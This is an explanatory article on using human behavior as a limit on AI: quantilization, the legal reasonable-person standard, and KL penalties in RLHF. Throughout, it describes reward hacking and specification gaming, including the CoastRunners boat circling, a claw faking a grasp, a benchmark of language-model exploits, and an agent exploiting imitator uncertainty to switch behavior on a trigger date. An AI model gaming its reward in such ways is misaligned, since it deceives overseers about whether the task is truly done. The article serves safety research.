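# Human behavior baselines and the reasonable-person standard as limits on AI action

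## What it means to limit an AI by human conduct

A human baseline is a description of human conduct that people use to limit an AI system or to judge what it does. The idea has two main versions. In quantilization, a mathematical method from AI safety research, the system picks at random from the better-scoring part of a list of things a person might do, so that its expected harm cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the harm people would do. The other version comes from the law of negligence, the legal wrong of harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. Courts compare a defendant with the reasonable person, an imagined careful person in the same circumstances, and several scholars now want to make a similar comparison for AI.

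### Why a measurable goal is not enough

Engineers train many AI systems by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which seldom covers everything the engineers want. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a cleaning robot whose designers want everything in its place, but whose reward depends only on how little clutter is visible. The robot could get the maximum reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

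In the best-known real case, researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's points as the reward, assuming that points would reflect progress along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

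A proxy score is a measurable goal that leaves out some of what the designers care about. Often they have no better option. In NetHack, a dungeon game, victory is so rare that an agent learns nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers reward the game score instead. At a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monsters. Scores based on human judgment can have the same problem. In one robotics experiment, people watched a mechanical claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

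Some language models that use software tools also take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates ranging from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a zero covers only the shortcuts that the benchmark tests for.

A list of forbidden shortcuts cannot cover everything an AI agent might do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, or whether it may hand part of the work to other agents, and a longer instruction would leave other gaps. Lawyers faced the same difficulty long ago, which is why the law contains standards as well as rules.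 For example, a rule sets a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, while a standard forbids driving too fast for the weather. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) points out that nobody could write down in advance every reasonable action for every possible situation.

Human conduct is an appealing standard for limiting an AI because people follow many rules that nobody has written down. For example, people who play CoastRunners understand that the point is to finish the race. A record of their play reflects that rule, so an agent that may not stray far from the record will mostly head for the finish line, even if it could score more points by doing something else. However, the record also includes the things people do badly.

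### Distributions, expected harm and hidden cost

Texting while driving is a useful example of something that people do badly, and it can carry the few technical terms the subject needs.

A probability distribution lists possible outcomes and the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to one. For the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, a survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) asked a representative sample of American drivers how often they had typed or sent a text or email while driving in the past 30 days. About 72 percent answered never, 8 percent once, 16.5 percent a few times, 2 percent fairly often and 1 percent regularly. These percentages give the probability of each answer for a driver picked at random.

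The base distribution is the same sort of list for a single decision. It gives each action open to the person and the probability that a person (or a member of some chosen group) would take it. The survey cannot provide one for texting, because somebody who texted once in a month presumably left the phone alone on many other occasions. To use invented figures, suppose that of every 100 messages drivers receive on the road, they leave 90 until they arrive, pull over to answer 7, and type a reply to 3 while moving. The base distribution is then 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

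Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If typing a reply while driving carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that does $1 million of damage, its expected harm is $10. If drivers type replies to 3% of messages and otherwise wait or pull over, and those alternatives are assumed to be harmless, the expected harm per message is 0.03 × $10, or 30 cents.

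Now suppose a delivery firm lets software decide. When a customer writes, the software tells the driver to wait, pull over or reply at once, and its proxy score is the speed of the reply. Software that maximizes this score will tell drivers to reply at once every time. Expected harm rises to $10 a message, about 33 times the human figure. This is a hidden cost, meaning harm from an action that the proxy score does not count. *New paper*, the post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the starker example of a system that sets out to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

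The software in this example takes an existing kind of misconduct, drivers typing at the wheel, and raises its rate from 3% to 100%. Quantilization limits this kind of shift by capping how far a system can raise the frequency of any action above the rate at which people choose it.

### Four meanings of "as people do"

An instruction to behave as people do can mean at least four things, and for texting they give different answers.

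Limiting an AI by human conduct can mean holding it to what people do on average. In the survey, 28 percent of drivers reported typing or sending a message while driving in the past month, and 38 percent reported reading one. Zhang and Steinbach warn that respondents may underreport conduct that others disapprove of, so the true shares may well be higher. An AI could also follow the average in different ways. Most drivers reported that they had not texted, so a system that copied the most common answer would never text, while one that copied the whole distribution would text occasionally.

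Human conduct can also mean what a particular group does. Whoever builds the baseline chooses the group, and that choice matters a great deal, as the survey's breakdown by age shows.

| Age of driver | Typed or sent a message while driving, past 30 days | Drove 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16–18 | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| 19–24 | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| 25–39 | 39.2% | 38.0% |
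| 40–59 | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| 60–74 | 13.9% | 30.9% |
| 75 and over | 4.5% | 40.9% |
| All drivers | 27.8% | 36.6% |

Drivers over 75 text at the wheel about a tenth as often as drivers in their early twenties, but they speed on residential streets about as often as everyone else. The samples for single age groups are small, so a gap of a few points means little. A designer who models an AI on a group because it is careful in one respect may also copy its ordinary behavior in others.

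Custom is another possible baseline. It is what people in a trade or activity usually do, and it differs from a plain average because others can see it and come to expect it. Among respondents, 88 percent thought that other drivers in their neighborhoods used a phone at the wheel at least sometimes. The question covered calls as well as texts, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 28 percent who admitted to texting, but most drivers evidently see phone use as normal. Drivers who saw more risky driving around them were also more likely to text at the wheel. They may be imitating others, or people who text may like to think everyone does.

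Finally, "as people do" can mean what a careful person ought to do. The same survey found that 93 percent of drivers consider texting or emailing while driving very or extremely dangerous, and that 94 percent expect the people who matter to them to disapprove. Many of the drivers who text must therefore think it wrong. Rane uses this example to distinguish the average person, who may occasionally text while driving, from the reasonable person, who would not take such an unjustifiable risk.

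Texting is an easy case because nearly everybody agrees about the danger. A spill on a grocery store floor is harder. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) ask how quickly the store has to clean it up and describe two ways to answer. One could measure how long most stores take, or ask how long they should take. Lawyers mostly insist that reasonable care is the second kind of judgment, though evidence of usual practice can inform it.

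Ordinary people seem to combine what is average with what is ideal when they judge what is reasonable. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked more than two hundred people about thirteen quantities, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. Their figure for a reasonable amount tended to fall between their figures for the average and the ideal. If jurors judge the same way, their view of what a careful person ought to do will shift with common practice, and a standard meant to correct bad habits will make some allowance for them.

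### Judging the act and judging the maker

Courts judge people and companies, not software. If the delivery firm's software tells a driver to type a reply and the driver hits a cyclist, a court can ask whether the driver was careless and whether the firm took reasonable care in choosing and running the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same arrangement in regulated professions, where many statutes attach a duty to a registered human being and the law attributes an automated system's conduct, "if at all", to whichever registered person is behind it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information that its chatbot had made up for a customer. In Rane's reading, it did not matter what the chatbot "intended", as long as a customer could reasonably believe the information.

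The reasonable-person standard therefore applies to AI in two ways. In one, it judges the people who build or use the system. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert who would be expected to take more care than a layperson because an expert knows more. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" which, despite its name, would also set the level of care the law requires of developers. It depends on whether the developer built in particular features, such as checkpoints that verify a user's constraints and logs for reconstructing where an agent drifted from its task.

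The other route applies the standard to the AI's own act. Rane wants researchers to train and test models directly for reasonable behavior, and treats the human standard as a minimum, so that police algorithms, for instance, should face at least the limits that bind officers, and ideally many more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a different test from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable at a task if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all those who perform it, human and machine. Because this test measures reasonableness by average conduct, the delivery software could pass it while still occasionally telling a driver to type at the wheel.

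Judging an AI system's act and judging its maker's conduct can lead to opposite verdicts. A system may do something no careful person would do even though its maker took every sensible precaution, and a reckless maker's system may behave well by luck. A victim has to seek compensation from the maker or the user, but an engineer deciding what the system may do next needs a standard for judging the act.

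To apply such a measure itself, an AI would at least need a sound idea of what people consider reasonable. Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and twenty-six language models twenty-five questions, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many weeks a builder may run late. Thirteen of the questions were Tobia's. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts and the others ideal ones, while the models gave only reasonable ones. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones, but they were more uniform, tended to favor governments and corporations, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings initial. Their study tested what models say about bare numbers, not how an agent behaves when pursuing a goal.

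The value of a human baseline as a limit depends on two questions. The first is whether it carries ordinary human wrongdoing into the AI. According to NHTSA's *National Distracted Driving Awareness Month Kickoff*, a statement from the US road-safety regulator, crashes involving a distracted driver killed 3,208 people in 2024, and the agency believes the true number is higher. A system that faithfully copied drivers would copy their distraction too. The second question is whether "no worse than typical people" is enough for an agent more capable than they are. A driver who texts endangers the people around one car, while delivery software can send the same instruction to a whole fleet at once. If the software can also estimate the odds of a crash on each stretch of road, its owners can hardly argue that they took the same risk as everyone else.

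## How quantilization caps harm relative to what people do

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015 as an alternative to always taking the action with the highest proxy score. The number q sets how far a quantilizer may depart from what people do.

### From a list of human actions to a choice

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a proxy score and a value of q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and drops the rest. Then it picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to how often people take them.

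In the delivery example, faster replies score better, so typing at the wheel (3 of every 100 messages) ranks first, pulling over (7) second and waiting (90) last. If q is 0.1, the software keeps the top 10 of every 100 cases, which are the 3 typed replies and the 7 stops. It therefore tells drivers to type at the wheel 30% of the time and to pull over 70% of the time. If q is 0.5, it keeps the top 50 cases, which include 40 of the 90 waits, so it tells drivers to type at the wheel 6% of the time, pull over 14% and wait 80%.

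Drivers on their own cause 30 cents of expected harm per message. The quantilizer causes 60 cents at q = 0.5 and $3 at q = 0.1, while the maximizer causes $10. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer is much safer than the maximizer but causes ten times the expected harm of the drivers it learned from.

### Why the cap holds

Those multiples, two and ten, are 1/q, and a short proof shows that no choice of proxy score can push them higher.

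Write p(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If a lies below the cut, Q(a) is zero. If it lies above, Q(a) is exactly p(a)/q, because the surviving probabilities add up to q and the quantilizer has to scale them back up to one. If the cut runs through a, only the part above the cut counts, so Q(a) is at most p(a)/q. For every action, then,

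Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. The proof never uses the actual values of c(a), which matters because a designer who knew them would put them into the proxy score.

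A quantilizer is guaranteed to be no more harmful than people only at q = 1, where it simply imitates them and gains nothing on the proxy score. Improving the score requires a smaller q, which allows more harm, up to twice the human level at q = 0.5 and up to a hundred times at q = 0.01.

A quantilizer will often do much less harm than the cap allows. If harmful actions score badly, they fall below the cut and the quantilizer does less harm than people do. The cap applies to the average harm over many draws, so any single draw can still be the most harmful action on the list.

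### One disaster in ten thousand

Suppose that one human action in 10,000 does $1,000,000 of hidden damage and the others do none, so an action drawn from the base distribution does $100 of hidden damage in expectation. Suppose also that the damaging action has the highest proxy score, as shortcuts often do.

| Agent | Chance of the damaging action | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
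| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0001 | Certain | $1,000,000 |
| Maximizer | Certain | $1,000,000 |

The protection lasts only while q is larger than the share of people who take the damaging action. Once q falls to 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer picks that action every time. If one person in ten took it, q = 0.1 would offer no protection, which is one way that ordinary wrongdoing gets through.

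*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chooser doesn't need to know which apple is rotten. The same paper warns that adjusting q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The example shows why testing may not help. A designer who tests 100 draws at q = 0.1 has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. If that encourages the designer to lower q to 0.01, the next 100 draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one million-dollar loss.

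### Why no other agent does better under the same cap

Suppose a designer requires that the agent's expected hidden cost never exceed 1/q times the base distribution's, wherever the hidden costs lie. Taylor proved that, among all agents that meet this requirement, the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score.

To see why, suppose q is 0.1 and an agent takes some action 20% of the time, while people take it only 1% of the time. The designer doesn't know which actions carry hidden costs. If that action carries all of them, the agent would do 20 times as much harm as people, which exceeds the limit of 10. To guarantee that it stays within the limit, the agent must keep the probability of every action at or below p(a)/q. It gets the best average score under these ceilings by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then doing the same for the next one, until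 the probabilities add up to one. An agent that does this is a quantilizer.

Many methods combine imitation with reward by adding a score for resembling what people do to the proxy score, but an agent that picks the action with the highest total can still do unlimited harm relative to the human level. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such an agent will pick the same action every time. If the actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the probability that a person would choose exactly that action is zero, so the possible hidden harm has no limit relative to what people do.

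A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw ten actions from the base distribution, score them and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most ten times its base probability, so expected harm is still capped at ten times the human level. The average score is slightly lower than that of a true quantilizer with q = 0.1. Very small values of q take a lot of computation, since a cap of a million times the human level requires a million draws.

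Quantilization assumes that the designer has a base distribution to draw from. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post, Adam Jermyn notes that nobody knows how to write down a distribution safe enough to sample many times, and suggests training a model on human actions instead. Such a model makes errors, and quantilizing can make them up to 1/q times as likely.

The optimality result leaves the choice of q to the designer. If people's hidden cost averages at most k, the quantilizer's average true value, counting everything the designer cares about, is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. With k at $100, as in the example above, moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the limit on average hidden cost by $9,000, so the move improves this guarantee only if the average proxy score rises by more than $9,000. When the best human actions score barely higher than the rest,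 plain imitation is the better choice. To make this comparison, the designer has to estimate k, which is an average of costs that nobody has measured.

### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so it counts unmeasured harm and ignores unmeasured good. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions each do $1 million of unmeasured good and the other half each do $1 million of unmeasured harm, so people break even on average. If the harmful half scores slightly better on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions and do $1 million of harm every time. The cap still holds, because people's harm alone averages $500,000 per action and the quantilizer only doubles it. But the quantilizer does none of the good that offsets people's harm.

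Taylor worried that everyday life might be like this. Leaving the house five minutes late could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to something wonderful or terrible. People can't tell which, so for them the possibilities roughly cancel out. A much more capable agent might be able to tell, and its proxy score might happen to favor the bad outcomes.

Carey worked out which strategy gives the best guarantee under different assumptions about hidden reward, meaning everything good or bad that the designers care about and the proxy score omits. In each case he assumes that human demonstrations aren't too bad, with an average hidden reward of at least −k. People may forget to write a rule down, but they mostly follow it when they demonstrate the task.

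Taylor's result applies when hidden harm can be of any size and hidden benefit can't exceed some limit. Quantilizing then gives the best guarantee, although the guarantee gets worse as the limit on benefit rises, for the reason shown in the $1 million example.

If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, quantilizing is never the best choice. A maximizer can lose at most the worst possible harm, and an imitator can lose at most k on average. Whichever of the two has the better guarantee beats every mixture of them.

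If harm and benefit are both unbounded, only pure imitation guarantees any limit on how much worse than people an agent can do. Any other agent takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first is very harmful and the second very beneficial, their effects can cancel out for people but leave the agent causing net harm, with no limit on how much.

A designer therefore has to decide which case a task belongs to before relying on the bound. A narrow task with a known type of shortcut may fit Taylor's assumption. A wide-ranging task with distant consequences probably belongs in the last case, where the only safe value of q is 1.

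### Three games with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a proxy score that differed from what he wanted. He ranked recorded human games by the proxy score and trained small neural networks to imitate the top fraction q of them, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared these networks with an imitator trained on all the recorded games and with a maximizer trained on the proxy score alone.

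| Game | Human games recorded | Proxy score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car over a hill as quickly as possible | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop forward | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
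| Video Pinball: score points without a known trick | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, even in the two where Carey's theorems gave no reason to expect it. Despite the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", they beat the imitator only in Hopper and lost to it in the other two games.

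In Hopper, quantilization worked as intended. Human players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting the games with the most lean also selected better games. This correlation failed only at extreme lean, where the maximizer fell over, and the quantilizer could not reach that extreme by selecting among human games.

The pinball result is more awkward because pinball was the one game that met Taylor's assumption. The trick could only lose points, so hidden reward could never rise above zero. But the quantilizers still did worse than imitation, and lowering q did not reliably raise even their proxy scores. Carey notes that his agents saw only a sample of human play and that the networks only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem. A small sample makes both problems worse, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The bound limits how much harm a quantilizer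 can do, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on four games will play well.

These 2019 tests used small games and five training runs for each agent, and the idea has mostly remained theoretical. According to LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, which collects forum posts on the subject and was last updated in December 2024, quantilizers are more useful for thinking about the problem than as a practical design. Researchers still cite Taylor's paper. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, lists it among works that try to reduce the risk from badly specified goals by limiting how hard an agent optimizes.

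### Many decisions in a row

A cap of ten times the human level on each decision can turn into a much larger multiple over several decisions.

Suppose ten delivery vans are crossing a narrow bridge when each driver gets a message. One stopped van does no harm, but ten block the bridge. If each driver stops 7% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stop is 0.07 to the power of 10, or about 3 in a trillion. The software with q = 0.1 tells each driver to stop 70% of the time. If it decides separately for each van, the chance that all ten stop is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. Each van is ten times as likely to stop as before, but the bridge is ten billion times as likely to be blocked.

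If a quantilizer makes n separate draws, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it would be for people. In Taylor's example, trading software buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, but the software could spell out any program of that length, including a dangerous AI.

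The problem arises only when harm comes from a combination of actions. If the harm of each message depends only on that message, ten messages at q = 0.1 cause $30 of harm, which is still ten times the $3 that drivers would have caused. Most everyday harm may well be of this kind, but a designer who assumes so gives up the protection against unknown costs that made the method attractive.

One solution is to treat the whole sequence as a single action and draw only once. This lowers performance somewhat. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and people name numbers at random, scoring 1 on average. An agent that draws each number separately from the top eighth scores 1.875 on average, and can make a harmful pair 64 times as likely as it is among people. An agent that draws both together, from the top eighth of all pairs, scores about 1.67 on average and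 can make a harmful pair only 8 times as likely.

The other solution is to keep separate draws and raise q. To keep the total multiple at ten over ten decisions, q has to be about 0.79. Over a hundred decisions it has to be about 0.98, which leaves the agent close to pure imitation. An agent that takes hundreds of small steps to finish a task would gain very little from quantilizing each one.

### Limiting whole policies

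The idea of drawing once for a whole sequence extends to choosing between policies, which are rules that specify what to do in every situation. Two lines of work have adapted quantilization to agents that act over long periods.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. A maximizer would stay in the shower forever. The paper's quantilizing agent explores every state it can reach, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there.

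Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that at most 0.1% of states give a false reward. Everitt and colleagues also assume that high rewards are common: at least 10% of states have a reward of 0.9 or more, at least 5% have 0.95 or more, and so on. They set the threshold at about 0.97, so at least 3% of all states pass it. Even if every false state passes, false states make up at most about 3% of those that do. An agent that picks at random among the passing states therefore reaches a genuine state with a probability of at least about 0.97, and its reward there is at least about 0.97. Its average reward is at least about 0.94, so it loses at most about 0.06 compared with the best possible agent, while a maximizer under the same conditions can lose almost everything.

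Other kinds of randomness don't work as well. Suppose one action leads to a good state, and a hundred others lead to a single other state with a false reward. An agent that usually maximizes and occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up in the false state. The quantilizing agent chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the actions that lead to them, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one.

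The same problem arises when an agent can't stay where it is and has to choose between policies. If many policies pass through the shower, most of the high-scoring ones may be different ways of getting there, and choosing between them at random doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues therefore select policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states. They say this version is impractical because it needs far too much data and computation.

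This work uses no human baseline. The agent picks evenly among states, and its safety depends on false rewards being rare in the world, whatever people do. If human conduct were the base distribution, safety would depend on how often people stand in the shower that gives the false reward, not on how many routes lead to it.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 posts on quantilal control also use a reference policy, which could be a person's. The agent doesn't know the penalty attached to each state, only that the average penalty for following the reference policy is limited. It looks for the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with that limit. Kosoy showed that this is the same as maximizing reward minus a term proportional to the largest ratio, across all states, of the time the agent spends in a state to the time the reference policy spends there. If people spend 1% of their time in some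 state and the agent spends 5%, the ratio is 5. If the agent goes somewhere the reference policy never goes, the ratio and the subtracted term are infinite.

This ratio doesn't multiply at each step, so the limit doesn't weaken over a long task as it does with separate draws. Kosoy also found an efficient algorithm for computing the policy, at least when the designer knows how actions lead from one state to another. But the designer has to assume that harm builds up state by state. The blocked bridge fits this assumption if each state's description includes every van's position. If it includes only one van's position, the limit doesn't cover the blockage.

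### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

A quantilizer might get around its own limit by handing the task to a maximizer. MIRI answers that if people almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. In the example above, if one person in 10,000 would do it, then at q = 0.1 the quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000 decisions. *Embedded Agency* raises a related worry that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers when it improves itself or builds new agents. If people often build ordinary maximizers, the base distribution won't prevent the quantilizer from building them too.

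In 2021 a forum user called itaibn0 made the more fundamental objection that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximizer that can output only a few bits, or yes-or-no choices. Suppose q is 1 in 1,024, or 2 to the power of −10, and there is a fixed list of strategies in random order. At least one of the first few thousand will almost certainly be in the top 1 in 1,024, and giving its position on the list takes a little over ten bits. So a maximizer limited to that many bits can output the number 2,317, and a machine that carries out that strategy will do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, a strategy that takes only ten bits to describe can't be very rare among all strategies if short ones are common. MIRI's researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output and had mostly found this unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 concluded that quantilization was a failure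 too.

The argument compares how well the two agents score, which doesn't show how much hidden harm they do. It also draws strategies from everything an agent could possibly do, favoring those that are short to describe. A base distribution of human actions instead weights actions by how likely people are to take them. "Go to a computer and type in this program" may be short to describe even though hardly anybody would ever do it. A maximizer with limited output could choose it every time, while a quantilizer based on human actions would almost never choose it.

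The objection is stronger as a point about usefulness. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a little over three bits of choice and performs roughly as well as the best of ten human attempts. With q at one in a million, it has about twenty bits, but the cap on harm rises to a million times the human level. If people would fail at a task in all of a billion attempts, a quantilizer based on their actions could succeed only if its q were so small that the cap gave almost no protection.

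## Learning from data what people would do

The delivery example has so far relied on an invented list of what drivers do. Real designers rarely have such a list, and an agent will often face situations that no one in the records of human conduct faced. Designers therefore train an imitation model on those records to predict what a person would do next, and use its predictions as the base distribution.

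The most familiar imitation models are language models. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, much of it written by people. Developers then often adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the score is only a proxy for people's preferences, the language model can learn shortcuts that raise the score without improving the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes a common safeguard in which developers penalize the language model for moving away from a reference model.

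### How far is the agent from the imitation model?

The penalty uses KL divergence. With p(a) for the imitation model's probability of action a and Q(a) for the agent's, it is

KL = Σ Q(a) × ln(Q(a)/p(a)).

The formula takes the natural logarithm of the factor by which the agent has changed each action's frequency, then averages these logarithms over the agent's own choices. The result is in nats.

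A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every action it keeps ten times as common, so it is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base. In general, a quantilizer is ln(1/q) nats from its base, or slightly less if the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability. Ten nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000. Even a few nats can allow a large change in behavior. Drivers type at the wheel for 3% of messages, so software that always tells them to do so is only 3.5 nats from the drivers.

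In RLHF, the agent maximizes its proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution, in which each action's base probability is multiplied by e raised to the power of its score divided by β, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If waiting scores 0, pulling over 1 and typing 2, the share of typed replies rises from 3% to about 17% with β = 1, and to about 54% with β = 0.5.

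A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. Under a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β, and an enormous score can outweigh a tiny base probability. KL divergence is also an average, so it can stay small even when one rare action becomes many times more likely.

Suppose the imitation model takes some action once in a million decisions and an agent takes it once in ten, with the relative frequencies of all other actions unchanged. The agent's KL divergence from the imitation model is only about 1.06 nats. A quantilizer with q of about 0.35 has the same divergence, but it can make no action more than about three times as common, whereas the agent makes this one 100,000 times as common. If the action does $1 million of hidden damage, the expected damage per decision is $1 for the imitation model,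 at most about $3 for the quantilizer and $100,000 for the agent.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Even a strict KL limit only keeps the agent close to the model of people, which may differ from the people themselves. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this gap can undo the safeguard. The version published at a conference in July 2025 (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues) makes the same central claims.

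The gap exists because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Training makes the imitation model give high probability to what people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose drivers never abandon their vans to answer a message, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the measure used in training, the model is off by only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copied the model exactly would have zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from real drivers, because it would sometimes abandon its van to answer a message.

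An imitator that reasons well has to give some probability to unlikely behavior that its data doesn't rule out. Suppose the records of drivers run from March 2024 to the end of 2027, so they contain no 29 February. One hypothesis is that drivers will carry on as before. Another is that they will do so until the next 29 February, then start typing a reply to every message as soon as it arrives. The second hypothesis is more complicated and less likely, but it fits the records just as well, so a careful imitator gives it a small probability.

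An agent trained to get fast replies can exploit that probability. On 29 February 2028 it starts telling every driver to type while driving. The first few instructions add a lot to the KL divergence because the imitator assigned them low probability. But each one is evidence for the odd hypothesis, and the imitator soon predicts that the next instruction will be the same. The agent can then continue while adding almost nothing to the divergence.

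Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. If switching to the new behavior takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps roughly a millionth of the weight, and the agent incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it then runs. Most of the extra bits describe the proxy score and the event that triggers the switch. "Do whatever gets the highest score" is a short instruction, so the penalty for nearly maximizing the score can be small even if no person in the records would ever behave that way.

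More data helps very little. The bound does not depend on the number of human actions in the records. Additional records only use up simple events that had never happened before, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues showed that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

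No computer can run the idealized imitator exactly, and real language models reason less thoroughly than it would. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any current system will fail this way, but it suggests that making the imitator a better reasoner won't remove the problem, since the leftover probability comes from sound reasoning about unfamiliar situations.

Changing how the distance is measured can make the problem worse. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability the agent has moved from some actions to others. An agent with a limit of 0.1 could move 10% of its choices to the highest-scoring action, even if people never take that action and the imitation of them is perfect. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

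### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether real language models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and was also the imitation model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive its wording was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the rating as a reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

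The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty, but either the agent found a strategy that scored so well that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They instead built an agent that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned much less than the others.

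With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so silent exchanges bring a steady reward. The teacher used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish mutual silence. The model then predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the new spacing or for making every reply empty, but the teacher still used nearly all of it moving toward silence.

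The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Pair compared | Share of pairs in which the first teacher was better | Share in which the first was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Original model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. An old language model is a weak judge of teaching, but the main result is clear enough from the transcripts without it.

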